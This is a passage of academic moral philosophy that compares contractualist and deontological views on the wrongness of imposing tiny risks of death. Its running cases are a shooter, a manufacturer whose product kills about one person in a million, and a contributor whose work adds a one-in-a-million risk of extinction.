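Ex post contractualists think that a victim has the same complaint whether or not anyone can identify them beforehand. The philosopher Michael Otsuka explored this idea in a series of cases, which Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, retells and extends. A comet is bringing a deadly pathogen to the United States, and the government can stop it in one of two ways. One will cost Bob Johnson of Boca Raton, Florida, a leg. The other gives each of 40 million Californians a one-in-40-million chance of dying. The cases differ in how this second risk works:

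- In Dust, a cloud will kill the one Californian who has a certain genetic predisposition. Nobody knows who that is.
- In Wheel, a gigantic roulette wheel in the sky will kill exactly one Californian, and the result is truly random.
- In Guns, each Californian has a gun pointed at them, and each gun has an independent one-in-40-million chance of firing.
- In Gas, which Steuwer added, there is a one-in-40-million chance that a gas becomes toxic and kills all Californians.

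Every case involves one expected death. Guns is structured like the manufacturer's act, and Gas is structured like the contributor's.

One forty-millionth of a complaint against death is trivial compared with losing a leg, so on Frick's view Bob should keep his leg in all four cases. Otsuka thinks Bob should lose it in both Dust and Wheel. When millions of football fans are each slightly annoyed, nobody suffers the combined annoyance, but in Dust a single Californian will suffer the whole loss, and the government can't name that person only because it doesn't know who it will be.

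In *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012) support the ex post view with a principle of rationality. Two children, Adam and Bill, will go blind unless a stranger called Teresa gives them both the same medicine. The first medicine leaves both with considerably impaired sight (0.8). The second leaves one child with perfect sight (1) and the other with a severe impairment (0.65), and each child has an even chance of getting perfect sight. The second is better for each child ex ante, because its expected score is 0.825. But Teresa cares about equality, and if she knew which child would lose out, she would choose the first medicine, whichever child it was. Since she knows what she would decide with full information, she should decide that way now. She could not justify the gamble to the loser by saying that it had seemed to be in his interest, because it seemed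 so only for lack of information.

This argument counts against the manufacturer, even if the product has a small benefit for everyone. Full information would almost certainly reveal about 8,200 people who would die for minor benefits to others. But Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve say that their argument implies nothing about cases in which everyone's outcomes are perfectly correlated, as they are in the contributor's gamble. If that gamble had a small benefit for everyone, full information would reveal either that everybody would die, so the contributor should stop, or that everybody would gain, so the contributor should go ahead. The contributor cannot know in advance which.

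Strictly speaking, the argument doesn't cover the manufacturer either, because there is a minuscule chance that the product kills nobody. Some ex post contractualists anticipate a victim's complaint only if a victim is certain. Steuwer objects that this gives extremely unlikely possibilities far too much weight. When a coin toss decides which of two people is harmed, the coin might land on its edge and harm neither, but that possibility can hardly make the toss easier to justify.

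Steuwer suggests that ex post contractualists should discount complaints by the chance that there will be a victim. To do this, we can rank the Californians in each possible outcome from worst off to best off. In Guns, there is a 63% chance that at least one person dies, so whoever turns out worst off has a complaint 63% as strong as one against certain death. The second worst-off has a 26% chance of dying, so their complaint is weaker. In Gas, all Californians live or die together, so even the worst-off has only a one-in-40-million chance of dying. Here the ex post view gives the same tiny complaints as the ex ante view.

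This puts ex post contractualists in a difficult position. If each death is equally bad however many others die, then Guns and Gas should be equally hard to justify. But the complaints in Gas can outweigh Bob's leg only if someone adds them up, and anyone who does so has to explain why the viewers' annoyance can't also add up to outweigh Jones's pain. One possible answer is that even a tiny chance of death is a more serious kind of complaint than annoyance. But Steuwer points out that ex ante contractualists could use the same answer to justify saving the Californian in Wheel, which would weaken the case for the ex post view. Steuwer concludes that ex post contractualists should accept the risk in Gas.

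### Moral gridlock

A more familiar objection to the ex post view is that it forbids much of ordinary life. Bridges, air travel and higher speed limits all lead to some people's deaths while giving smaller benefits to many others. Fried argues that if everyone could foresee and veto whatever was going to kill them, they would veto virtually every principle for action, a result that the philosopher John Broome called "moral gridlock". James (2012), in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope*, adds that contractualists can't avoid this by pointing to the burdens of taking more care or giving up valuable opportunities, since these are unlikely to outweigh an objection to premature death. James therefore recommends the ex ante view, but recognizes that its defenders must explain how it differs from ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

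Discounting an objection by the chance that anyone dies can help justify a single car journey, but not a national speed limit, because a death is practically certain over enough journeys. The judgement then depends on how many journeys we consider together. Fried finds it absurd to judge a vaccination campaign differently depending on whether it is described as a one-in-a-million risk to each of 10 million people or as ten expected deaths among them.

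In Steuwer's example, a pollutant will make every Californian lose a little finger unless the authorities treat the water with a chemical that gives each person an independent one-in-40-million chance of dying. If the state decides for everyone, there is a 63% chance that the treatment will kill someone. If Santa Barbara County decides for its 450,000 residents, the chance is only about 1%, which may be low enough to make the treatment permissible. Every county of that size or smaller could reason in the same way, although each resident's risk is the same whoever decides. A manufacturer could exploit this by splitting into 820,000 firms with 10,000 customers each. Each firm would have about a 1% chance of killing anyone, but about 8,200 people would still die.

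Steuwer holds a version of the ex ante view that discounts complaints by people's real chances of harm, regardless of what anyone knows about those chances. In Dust, the Californian with the predisposition is *doomed*, because that particular person will certainly die if the government releases the cloud. The victim in Wheel is only *luckless*, because they had the same excellent chance of survival as everyone else. Bob should therefore lose his leg in Dust but not in Wheel. The president could address an apology to the doomed Californian without knowing who that was, but before the wheel spins there is no particular person to apologize to.

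A wartime story, perhaps apocryphal, supports this distinction. Bomber crews at an Allied air base had only a one-in-four chance of surviving their missions. Half of them could have survived if the other half had flown with more bombs and too little fuel to return, but this plan was rejected. Since the plan would have saved lives, Steuwer thinks the best explanation for its rejection is an objection to dooming people.

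The distinction assumes that some events are truly random, and Rüger doubts that a moral theory should depend on this. Steuwer replies that a coin toss can be random at the level where people choose and act, even if the underlying physics is deterministic.

Suikkanen proposes a compromise in which people can object both to what happened to them and to the risk they faced. If someone plays Russian roulette on you and the gun doesn't fire, you can still object to the risk, and if it does fire, your family can object on your behalf to both the risk and your death. Likewise, a child who dies under Vaccine 2 can object to death and to a 0.1% risk of it, while a child under Vaccine 1 can object to a paralysed leg and to a 100% risk of getting one. If the complaints about risk are strong enough, the child's complaints against Vaccine 1 outweigh those against Vaccine 2, and Vaccine 2 is permissible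 after all.

It seems odd, though, to let a child object once to a paralysed leg and again to the certainty of getting it. The compromise also doesn't specify how strong complaints about risk are. Suikkanen shows that one can adjust their strength to match a range of opinions about when to help the larger group. This protects the theory from counterexamples, but it also means the theory alone doesn't settle whether a one-in-a-million risk of death is a grave wrong or a trivial one.

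### The three agents compared

The table compares the shooter, the manufacturer and the contributor under these views. The first row gives total expected deaths, and the other rows give the strongest complaint any one person has.

| | Shooter | Manufacturer | Contributor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adding up expected deaths | 8,200 | 8,200 | 8,200 |
| Ex ante, by what anyone knows (Frick) | certain death | one-in-a-million chance of death | one-in-a-million chance of death |
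| Ex ante, by real chances (Steuwer) | certain death | certain death if the product kills people with a predisposition, one in a million if the deaths are random | one-in-a-million chance of death |
| Ex post, discounted by the chance that anyone dies | certain death | practically certain death | one-in-a-million chance of death |

Contractualists disagree mostly about the manufacturer. Ex ante contractualists who go by what anyone knows group the manufacturer with the contributor, while ex post contractualists who discount complaints group the manufacturer with the shooter. The contributor's position is the same on all three contractualist views because, when a risk is all-or-nothing, the person who ends up worst off was never in more danger than anyone else.

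The contributor's entry in the third row assumes that the outcome is truly random. It might already be settled, for example because the technology has a hidden flaw that makes it deadly. Then either everyone would be doomed or nobody would. But unlike in Dust, the contributor could not pick out, under any description, a person they knew to be doomed, so it still seems right to discount each complaint to one in a million.

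Giving full weight to every possible death, however unlikely, would make the contributor's act as objectionable as the shooter's. Fried thinks a consistent ex post view requires this. But then driving to the shops would be just as objectionable, since the trip might kill someone. The only other way to equate the contributor's act with the shooter's is to add up different people's complaints, which contractualists reject in cases like Jones's.

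On the ex ante view, people have equally strong complaints against the manufacturer and the contributor only if they care about nothing but their own survival. Someone who dies from the product can expect their children to live on, while someone who dies in an extinction cannot. Scanlon allows objections based on more than a person's own wellbeing, so this difference could make each person's complaint against the contributor somewhat stronger. But the complaint would have to become a million times stronger to match that of one of the shooter's victims.

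This doesn't mean that the contributor's act is a millionth as wrong as the shooter's. Scanlon's theory is a test of whether an act is permissible. Using the strongest complaint to measure how wrong an act is would imply, awkwardly, that killing 8,200 people is no worse than killing one. Scanlon does let numbers break ties between equally strong complaints, which suggests that the shooter's act is worse than a single murder, but not how much worse. Contractualism therefore gives a reason to reject equating the contributor with the shooter, but no way to measure how much worse the shooter's act is.

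### Consent and shared benefit

A weak complaint can still be decisive if there is no opposing complaint. If the contributor's work has no benefits that count, not even a salary, then 8.2 billion people have a reason to object to it and nobody has a reason to object to stopping it. All contractualists should then condemn it. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve reach the same result by extending their principle: one should avoid an option if full information might count against it and could never count in its favour.

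This changes if everyone benefits. Suppose the contributor's work is worth an hour of life to each person. Someone with 50 years left loses only 26 minutes of expected life to the risk, so the gamble is in that person's interest. If it is in everyone's interest, ex ante contractualists should permit it. So should ex post contractualists who discount complaints, because nobody has to die so that somebody else can gain. The same benefit would justify the manufacturer's product only on the ex ante view. An ex post contractualist can therefore justify a small risk of extinction more easily than a product that is sure to kill about one person in a million. People who are averse to catastrophe will think the product should be easier to justify, but Scanlon's contractualists cannot object that extinction would be worse for the world, because they exclude impersonal reasons of that kind.

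In practice, some people would gain little or nothing. Steuwer thinks a slightly risky vaccination programme can be permissible even if a few unidentified people are already immune to the vaccine and cannot benefit. Steuwer also thinks most acceptable large-scale risks have widespread but not universal benefits. People who are left out still have a complaint, but it may be weaker than the complaints of those who would miss a substantial benefit if the risk were not taken.

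Consent could remove a complaint. Scanlon thinks a construction project may endanger its workers only if they have agreed to the risk. Nobody has asked 8.2 billion people whether they accept the contributor's gamble, and those who refused could not opt out, because the risk falls on everyone or no one. Giving each of them a veto would lead to moral gridlock again. Fried argues more generally that one cannot separate the moral force of consent from whether the risk was reasonable.

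Contractualists may instead ask what people *would* agree to. Steuwer gives such hypothetical consent no weight if people would agree only because they were badly informed, as the doomed person in Dust might. That problem doesn't arise for the contributor's gamble if the outcome is truly random, since there is then no hidden conflict of interests. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve hold that respect for autonomy requires deferring to people's wishes only about choices that are theirs to make. Teresa may therefore overrule Adam and Bill even if they are adults, because the medicine belongs to her. The contributor doesn't own other people's lives, so an actual refusal should count for more than Adam's or Bill's preference about the medicine.

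Compensation is another way to answer a complaint. Endörfer argues that ex ante contractualism has trouble accounting for what we owe to the victims of risky but socially beneficial practices. After an extinction, nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation, so the contributor could only compensate people beforehand, for bearing the risk.

The hardest case for the ex ante view is one in which most of the benefit goes to the contributor. Giving up a career is a far greater loss than 26 minutes of expected life, so the contributor's complaint against having to stop is stronger than the complaint of each of the 8.2 billion other people, just as the trapped miner's complaint is stronger than that of each of a million colleagues. But Frick himself allows the overall loss of life to count when the numbers get that large. An ex ante contractualist who agrees has to count the 8,200 expected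 deaths as a consideration separate from anyone's complaint.

Another reply doesn't require adding up different people's complaints. Scanlon's test applies to general principles, and a principle that permits one engineer to add a one-in-a-million risk permits others in the same position to do the same. James makes a similar point about driving: the risk of killing someone on one trip to the store may be too small for the driver to consider, but the risk over thousands of trips can matter to whoever sets the traffic rules. If 100,000 engineers each added an independent one-in-a-million risk, every person alive would face a 9.5% chance of dying. Someone with 50 years left would lose nearly five years of expected life, which would give that one person a serious complaint. But the complaint is against the principle that permits all the engineers to go ahead, and each engineer still adds a risk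 of one in a million.

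## Whether the wrong of killing can be multiplied by its probability

Contractualists compare complaints, but they have no unit for measuring how much worse one wrong is than another. An obvious solution is to multiply the wrong of killing a person by the probability of killing them. A one-in-a-million chance of killing someone would then be a millionth as wrong as killing them. The contributor, who imposes that chance on 8.2 billion people, would do exactly as much wrong as the shooter.

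Tenenbaum (2017), in *Action, Deontology, and Risk*, calls the general idea behind this the *multiplicative model*. On this model, whether an act is right given the agent's beliefs depends on a function of products, each being the probability of a possibility times a value assigned to it. The definition is deliberately loose, so the possibilities can be outcomes or acts, and the value can be any number, such as one representing how serious it is to break a duty. A rule that forbids an act once the product passes a cutoff also fits the model.

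The argument needs a more specific version of Premise 2, the claim that equally bad acts are equally wrong. If w is the wrong of killing one person for certain, then the wrong of an act with probability p of killing n people has to be p × n × w, or 8,200w for both the shooter and the contributor.

This formula assumes that wrongs add up across victims, which contractualists deny. It also assumes that a wrong shrinks in proportion to its probability, which even someone who accepts the first assumption can doubt.

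Consequentialists, who judge acts by their outcomes, have a good reason to accept both assumptions. If acting rightly means producing as much good as possible, it makes sense to weight each possible result by its probability, as an investor would. Deontologists think that some acts, such as killing an innocent person, violate a duty even when they would do more good than harm, and many of them don't derive the duty from the value of any outcome. Suppose lying is wrong because it expresses disrespect. Tenenbaum points out that this doesn't imply that risking a lie is also disrespectful, let alone in proportion to the risk. Deontologists also can't defend this weighting by saying it gives the best results over many decisions, because they don't think the point of a duty is to minimize the total number of violations.

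### Any risk, or only certainty

Deontologists can't ignore probability, however. Tenenbaum traces the difficulty to the philosophers Robert Nozick, Dennis McKerlie, and Frank Jackson and Michael Smith. If a duty not to kill forbids every act that might kill someone, it forbids everything, since even a trip to the shops might. But a duty that forbids only acts certain to kill would forbid almost nothing, not even what the shooter does, since guns sometimes jam.

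Treating a killing as infinitely bad doesn't help, because infinity multiplied by any positive probability is still infinity. Smith (2025), in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, imagines a doctor with three medicines for an otherwise fatal disease. One has a 20% chance of triggering a fatal reaction, another a 1% chance, and the third a far smaller chance. On this view all three are equally bad, so the doctor may give any of them. The view also makes the contributor's act as bad as the shooter's, but it makes a trip to the shops just as bad, since the trip has some chance of killing someone.

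A natural compromise is to forbid an act only if the probability that it kills an innocent person is above some threshold, such as 5%. Jackson and Smith object that acts that are each below the threshold can exceed it together. Suppose two people are attacking you, and for each there is an independent 4% chance that the attacker is innocent, in the sense of not being responsible for the threat. The rule permits shooting either one. But the chance that at least one of them is innocent is 1 − 0.96², or about 7.8%, so the rule forbids shooting both, even though that is just shooting one and then the other.

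The same problem arises for small contributions to a catastrophe. Suppose the threshold is 1 in 10,000, and an engineer adds an independent one-in-a-million risk of extinction every week. Each week's risk is far below the threshold, but the total exceeds it in the 101st week. The duty then permits each week of work but forbids a two-year plan to do it. If 101 engineers each contribute for one week, the team exceeds the threshold although each member's risk is far below it. Lowering the threshold doesn't solve this, because people can always divide the work into smaller pieces.

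Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch replied to Jackson and Smith that the threshold should apply to each potential victim separately, because individuals have claims against being killed and no combined person has a claim against the combined risk. This would explain why a country may have criminal courts even though they will almost certainly convict some innocent people.

Tenenbaum answers with a case in which driving to a sports shop now would release a virus from your car. Exactly one person in the world is vulnerable to the virus at any time, and it will spread from host to host until it finds and kills that person. Somebody is practically certain to die within the hour, though each person's risk is only about one in 7 billion. You clearly may not go shopping. The manufacturer's product has the same structure but kills about 8,200 people, so a threshold for each victim would be far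 too lenient on the manufacturer. Such a threshold doesn't solve the problem of weekly contributions either, since an all-or-nothing risk adds to the same people's danger every week.

### Endangering as a different act

Tenenbaum rejects thresholds along with the rest of the multiplicative model, but he still thinks probability matters. Suppose a driver could save days by taking a truckload of wheat across farmland where children often play, in a truck so high that the driver wouldn't see them. Crossing would be wrong, and it can't become permissible in July because the children are on holiday and more of them are about. Now suppose the truck carries food to a famine during harvest season, when a strictly enforced rule keeps children off the fields. The driver ought to cross, and that duty can't disappear because the famine has worsened.

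These judgements support only the claim that if an act is wrong because it might kill someone, a greater chance of killing can't make it permissible. They don't establish an exact exchange rate between the chance of killing a child and the chance of feeding the hungry. Someone can accept the claim without thinking that ten times the risk is ten times as wrong.

Tenenbaum's next case suggests that there is no exact probability at which risking a bystander's life becomes wrong. You could shoot an attacker, but a bystander is running towards the line of fire and you would very probably hit her. If it is wrong to shoot, it seems just as wrong to shoot after moving your aim by a millimetre, which would still stop the attacker and make hitting her very slightly less likely. Standard decision theory implies that a millimetre must sometimes matter, because its continuity axiom requires an exact probability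 at which shooting is as good as holding fire, and near that point a millimetre would change the verdict. Tenenbaum thinks it more plausible that the boundary between seriously endangering a bystander and exposing her to a trivial risk is vague. Tenenbaum acknowledges that anyone who holds this view has to explain why a long series of such shifts can matter when no single shift does.

In another case, a person in a boat sees three people drowning in the left bay and three in the right, and has time to reach only one bay. The chance of arriving in time is 98% for the right bay and 97% for the left. Tenenbaum thinks the rescuer may toss a coin to give both groups a fair chance, although going right has the higher expected value. A defender of the multiplicative model could reply that the two options are roughly equal in value. But tossing a coin still seems permissible with 20 people in each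 bay, while the rescuer would have to save five people rather than three if both rescues were certain. If the values are precise enough to require saving the five, they seem too precise to permit the coin toss.

That judgement becomes less secure as the numbers grow. If each bay held a million people, tossing a coin would lead to 5,000 more deaths on average than going right, and fairness hardly seems to justify that. The case may show that small differences in probability don't matter when few lives are at stake, but the contributor's gamble involves a small probability and the largest possible number of lives.

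Tenenbaum proposes that duties apply to kinds of intentional act, and that risk changes which kind of act a person performs. Killing someone, endangering someone's life and imposing a trivial risk are different acts with different rules. A deontologist might hold that one ought not to kill, may endanger a life only to secure a very significant good, and may impose trivial risks for small goods. The second rule might permit a high-speed car chase to stop a murderer, but not to get an apology from a driver who cut you off.

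Probability alone doesn't determine which rule applies. Tenenbaum, who claims to be a below-average driver and a terrible shot, might be more likely to kill a man by driving him home than by firing a few shots at him from ten metres, but only the shots would count as endangering him. Likewise, taking a child white-water rafting may be permissible, while holding a baby out of a high window to give it fresh air is not, and we can be confident of this without knowing which is riskier.

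The shooter plainly breaks the rule against killing. The manufacturer's act is like releasing the virus, and spreading the danger across many people doesn't make it a milder kind of act. The contributor is harder to classify. The risk to any one person looks trivial, since people impose one-in-a-million risks on each other for small conveniences. But the contributor also endangers everyone alive, and Tenenbaum's sample rules don't specify how the number of people endangered affects what kind of act it is.

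Another of Tenenbaum's examples suggests that the stakes matter. A llama's owner charges children $20 to pet it and knows that it doesn't spit. The owner then hears that the next child has an allergy so severe that llama saliva would leave her in agony for life. The evidence about the llama hasn't changed, but the owner no longer seems to know that petting it is safe enough. If higher stakes can undermine knowledge, odds that are good enough for one passenger may not be good enough for humanity. The contributor's act would then count as endangering, and only a very significant good could justify it.

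If Tenenbaum is right, we can't calculate the wrong of 8,200 expected deaths by multiplying the wrong of killing by its probability, because the wrong of endangering people is not a fraction of the wrong of killing them. But this doesn't show that the contributor's act is less wrong than the shooter's. Tenenbaum accepts that the wrong of imposing a risk depends on how wrong or bad it would be if the harm came about. Endangering everyone should therefore be much worse than endangering one person, though we can't work out how much worse from rules about kinds of act.

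The proposal handles accumulated risk better. Suppose you sometimes take your dog to the office, where one unidentified colleague is allergic to dogs and would have a serious reaction only if the three of you were stuck in a lift. Riding the lift with the dog occasionally is permissible. If you become the lift operator and take the dog to work every day, you seriously endanger your colleague, even though each ride is as safe as before. Tenenbaum concludes that every act in a series can be permissible while the series is not, because carrying out the series is a different act. But sometimes a series is equivalent to a single act. Firing six six-chamber revolvers at somebody once each, with one bullet in each revolver, is no better than firing one such revolver once with four bullets in it, since the chance of a shot is about two in three either way.

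An engineer who makes one small contribution and an engineer who plans a hundred may therefore be doing different things. But Tenenbaum adds that when there is no point in doing something once, the wrongness of the series can "trickle down" to each act in it. For example, there is little point in going to war to shoot at the enemy sporadically. A single contribution to a technology that needs thousands seems similar, so a contributor can't always defend it in isolation.

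### Absolute duties and tiny risks of enormous harm

Other philosophers have tried to fit absolute duties, which no amount of good can outweigh, into a more precise theory of risky choice. The simplest approach is to ignore possibilities whose probability is below some threshold. With a high enough threshold, the contributor's gamble would count as harmless. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, shows how implausible this is by imagining a car wired to launch all the world's nuclear warheads if it hits a pedestrian. If the chance of hitting someone is below the threshold, this approach implies that a driver should be as willing to take this car as an ordinary one.

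Smith describes a further problem with ignoring small probabilities. Your friend has a headache, and you have 10 million identical pills, of which ten are deadly and the rest are painkillers. If you hand over a pill at random, the chance that it is deadly is one in a million, the same as the contributor's chance of killing everyone. Suppose you may ignore chances below one in 5 million. The chance of giving your friend a deadly pill is too high to ignore, but the chance of giving any particular deadly pill is only one in 10 million. If you list the deadly pills separately, you can ignore each of them, and so ignore the danger entirely. If you list the painkillers separately too, you end up ignoring every possible result.

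Smith proposes ignoring results that would be abnormal, meaning those that would need a special explanation, rather than those that are improbable. If a short drive by a sober driver in a well-maintained car killed someone, there would have to be a special explanation, such as a brake failure or a pedestrian running into the road. A driver may therefore ignore that risk. But if you pick a pill at random and it is deadly, no special explanation is needed. Smith concludes that you may never ignore this risk, even if only one pill in a billion is deadly.

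As stipulated, the contributor's gamble is like picking a pill. It has a known chance of killing everyone, and nothing has to go unusually wrong for that to happen. Under Smith's theory, the contributor therefore can't ignore it. Once a risk counts, Smith multiplies deaths by their probabilities, which gives the contributor's act the same score as 8,200 certain deaths. If extinction were instead an abnormal result, like a fatal accident on a short drive, the contributor could treat the same one-in-a-million chance as zero. Smith recognizes that separating the two kinds of risk is troubling, because an abnormal result can still be quite probable, and someone might then be allowed to ignore a large risk.

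Barrington instead keeps small probabilities but has agents first discard every act whose expected violation of duty is too great, and then choose the best of those that remain. In Barrington's illustration, killing one person scores −10 million, and agents discard any act with an expected score below −1,000. An ordinary drive to work, with a one-in-a-million chance of killing one person, scores −10, so it is permissible if it does enough good. Driving the nuclear car has the same chance of killing 8 billion people, so it scores −80 billion, and no benefit can justify it.

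The contributor and the shooter both score −82 billion, far below the cutoff. Barrington doesn't commit to a way of ranking discarded acts, but the two would tie on the most obvious ranking, which is by score. The cutoff also rules out any act with more than about a 1 in 82 trillion chance of killing everyone, which may be too strict even for some ordinary scientific research. And Jackson and Smith's problem returns, because 101 drives to work score −1,010 if we judge them as a single plan.

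Lee-Stronach, in *Morality, Uncertainty*, proves that this problem is hard to avoid. No fixed limit on how risky an act may be can meet all of these conditions:

- Every act is either permissible or impermissible.
- Some acts that might violate an absolute duty are permissible.
- Some acts that might not violate it are impermissible.
- The verdict on a series of acts doesn't depend on whether we describe them separately or together.

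The proof assumes that an act's moral features don't depend on which other acts go with it. Tenenbaum avoids the proof's conclusion by rejecting this assumption, holding that a series of acts can have moral features that the individual acts lack.

Lee-Stronach identifies two alternatives that do meet the conditions. One ranks options by their expected wrongs and considers the good they do only to break ties. No benefit could then justify the contributor's gamble if there were a safer option, but nor could any benefit justify a drive to the shops if staying at home were even slightly safer. The other caps how much an act's good consequences can count when they conflict with a duty. A great benefit could then outweigh a small chance of killing someone, but never a certain killing. Lee-Stronach justifies both with the idea that the moral value of doing good depends on not doing wrong to achieve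 it. If someone tortures a child to make other people happy, those people's happiness may count for little or nothing in favour of the act.

Both alternatives still multiply wrongs by their probabilities. They differ from consequentialism in how much good it takes to outweigh a wrong, but that difference doesn't matter here because the contributor's work has no benefits that count. As long as killing twice as many people is twice as wrong, the contributor's work is again as wrong as the shooter's act on both views.

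One could break the tie by capping wrongs too, so that killing 8.2 billion people is less than a million times as wrong as killing 8,200. But caps have odd effects when the numbers are large. Barrington imagines a limit on how much saving lives can count. Once someone is going to save 5 million lives, saving one more can matter less than saving a dollar. With a similar limit on the wrong of killing, someone who had killed millions could kill another person and do hardly any further wrong.

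### How people judge uncertain killings

Ordinary moral judgements also seem to follow the multiplicative model, at least for harm. Ryazanov, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond killing one to save five*, ran four studies of dilemmas in which someone can save people only by harming others. They varied the number of people on each side and the probability that each group would live or die. Their main measure was the *expected ratio*:

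(lives saved × probability of saving them) / (lives ended × probability of ending them)

For example, killing one person for certain to save five has an expected ratio of five lives saved to one death. So does taking a 50% chance of killing two people to save five.

The first study tested whether people's judgements depend on how many lives an act saves for each life it ends. The second confirmed that this ratio matters, not the difference between lives saved and lives lost. Killing one person to save five and killing ten to save 50 have the same ratio, although the differences are four and 40 lives. The third study held the expected ratio constant and tested whether people judge a chance of killing some people the same as killing fewer for certain. Participants' judgements followed the expected ratio closely. The fourth study made saving people uncertain instead, and judgements departed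 from expected value.

Ryazanov and colleagues take the results as evidence that people are *threshold deontologists*, who think that killing is wrong unless it does enough good. The third study also gives some support to the multiplicative model by suggesting that people discount a possible killing by its probability. The different result for saving is a problem for the microdoom arithmetic, which multiplies possible lives saved by their probability. If these judgements carried over to extinction, they would support multiplication more strongly for assigning blame than for claiming credit.

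It isn't clear that the findings carry over to extinction. The researchers deliberately avoided dilemmas that weigh one life against the population of a city or a nation, and extinction would kill far more people than that. They also studied when people accept killing for a benefit. Someone can use the expected ratio to decide when a killing is justified without thinking that two unjustified acts with the same expected deaths are equally wrong.

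### Whether riskier killings are worse

Lazar holds that riskier killings are worse, which makes probability part of the wrong of killing itself. In one version of the demolition case, the worker believes there is a 1% chance that someone is inside the building, and in a second she believes the chance is 80%. In both she goes ahead and kills Bruce, who was trapped there. Lazar thinks the killing was worse in the second version. Many philosophers would say instead that the killing was equally wrong in both, but that she is more to blame in the second, or that given her beliefs it was wrong to go ahead only in the second.

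Lazar argues that taking a higher risk of killing someone shows less respect for that person's life. If a worker demolishes a building for profit despite an 80% chance of killing Bruce, she treats his life as worth no more than 1.25 times the profit. At a 1% chance, the limit is 100 times the profit, which may still be too low but is much less contemptuous. Lazar also argues that the higher risk makes Bruce less secure. By going ahead at 80%, the worker shows that she would do the same at any lower probability, and Bruce's survival depends much more on luck than it would at 1%.

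Derek Parfit disagreed about cases like Russian roulette, in which the killer aims a partly loaded revolver at someone. He thought that if the gun fires, the number of bullets makes no difference to how wrong the killing was. Lazar replies by imagining a revolver with 1,000 chambers. It seems worse to kill someone after loading 999 of them than after loading one. If we find it hard to notice a difference, that may be because the intention to kill is so terrible that we overlook everything else.

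The argument from respect favours the contributor less than one might expect. Suppose an engineer takes the one-in-a-million gamble for $200,000. By Lazar's reasoning, the engineer values the lives of all 8.2 billion people at no more than $200 billion, or about $24 each. A hired killer who shoots 8,200 people for the same fee also values their lives at no more than about $24 each. This comparison assumes that the engineer weighs lives by the probability that they will be lost. An engineer who disregards small risks may be careless without putting such a low price on anyone's life.

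The argument from security favours the contributor, because the shooter's victims had no chance of survival, while the contributor has only shown a willingness to take a very small risk with people's lives. This supports the discount that Lazar's view gives the contributor if the catastrophe happens.

Lazar suggests that the wrongfulness of an act is roughly proportional to the probability that it will kill. Taken literally, this discount is far too lenient. Someone who actually killed 8.2 billion people after a one-in-a-million gamble would have done only as much wrong as the shooter. To judge the gamble beforehand, we would have to multiply by the probability again, because the killings might not happen. The gamble would then be less than a hundredth as wrong as one certain killing, or about as wrong as taking a 9% chance of killing one person.

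But Lazar's arguments don't require such a steep discount. Killing somebody violates their right to life however unlikely their death was, and disrespect and insecurity make that violation worse. In an artificial example about targets who may not be innocent, Lazar scores the killing of an innocent person at −100 if the killer was certain of their innocence. The killing keeps at least half that weight however strongly the killer believed they were not innocent. If the same minimum applied to the chance of death, the contributor's gamble would be about half as wrong as the shooter's act. Anyone who accepts Lazar's view and adds up wrongs across victims can reject exact equality, but may still have to regard the gamble as comparable to thousands of killings.

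However, Lazar's principle applies only to acts that kill someone. In 999,999 cases out of a million the contributor kills nobody, so there is no killing that the disrespect or the insecurity could make worse. If the contributor still does wrong in those cases, imposing the risk must be wrong in itself.

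## What luck changes when nobody dies

A contributor who never kills anyone has still imposed a *pure risk*, a risk of harm that never occurs. The usual example is Russian roulette played on a sleeping victim. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, imagines someone who loads one chamber of a revolver, spins the cylinder, aims at a sleeper's head and pulls the trigger. The hammer falls on an empty chamber and the sleeper never finds out, so nobody suffers injury or fear. Yet the player seems to have violated the sleeper's rights. No amount of pleasure could justify the game, a bystander would have been allowed to use force to stop it, and the player deserves punishment.

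The contributor's gamble has about a one-in-a-million chance of killing 8.2 billion people. If nobody dies, what the contributor is to blame for depends on whether the survivors were harmed, wronged or neither.

### Harm, wrong or neither

Finkelstein argued in *Is Risk a Harm?* (2003) that a risk can itself be a harm, because people have a legitimate interest in avoiding unwanted risks. On this view, imposing such a risk on someone makes them worse off even if nothing comes of it.

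The argument from expected deaths would be stronger if a risk of death were itself a harm. If a one-in-a-million risk of death is a millionth as harmful as death, the contributor does actual harm equal to 8,200 deaths, whether or not anyone dies. But the shooter's victims also faced a risk of death, in their case a certainty, before they died. If the risk and the death are separate harms, the shooter inflicted both, and did twice as much harm as a contributor who killed nobody. To make the two equal, a defender of the argument would have to say that the risk does not count as a separate harm when the person dies.

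Rowe, in *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*, asks when a risk is supposed to harm someone. In one case, Beth points a gun at Adam, who doesn't know about it. A lottery machine with 20 balls will fire the gun if it draws number 13. There is no risk before she switches the machine on, and the outcome is settled once it draws a ball, so the risk could only harm Adam while the balls are tumbling. But if a perfect predictor told Adam's guardian that number 13 wouldn't come up, the guardian would pay nothing to stop the machine. Rowe concludes that the risk itself doesn't set back Adam's interests. The argument is weaker if the draw is truly random, since nobody could then predict the result.

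The legal philosopher John Oberdiek thinks that a risk harms people by taking away safe options. If Beth sets a trap on a path, Adam can no longer walk there safely, whether or not he ever tries to. Oberdiek calls this a non-material harm because it diminishes Adam's autonomy without physically injuring him. Rowe objects that Oberdiek measures risk by the evidence available to a reasonable person, and that evidence can be misleading. If Beth plays Russian roulette on Adam with a cartridge that she reasonably but wrongly believes is live, his risk is one in six on her evidence, but his bench is as safe as ever. It is also hard to say which option the contributor takes away, because everything people might do, including staying at home, becomes very slightly more dangerous.

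Rowe holds that someone can wrong a person without harming them. By playing Russian roulette on Adam, Beth treats his life as hers to gamble with, even if the cartridge is a blank. Rowe adds that the wrong is less serious because the risk is not a harm. This view does not settle which risks are wrongs, since almost everything people do puts somebody at risk.

Smith's example of an innocent risk is making toast, which could start a fire that kills a neighbour. A right against any risk of harm would forbid it. The philosopher David McCarthy accepts such a right but thinks good enough reasons can override it. Smith replies that a right must be worth very little if somebody's desire for toast can override it. A right against only high risks would permit too much. If it covered risks above one in 500,000, a player would be allowed to choose among 100,000 revolvers, which brings the risk down to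 one in 600,000, and then shoot at the sleeper for fun.

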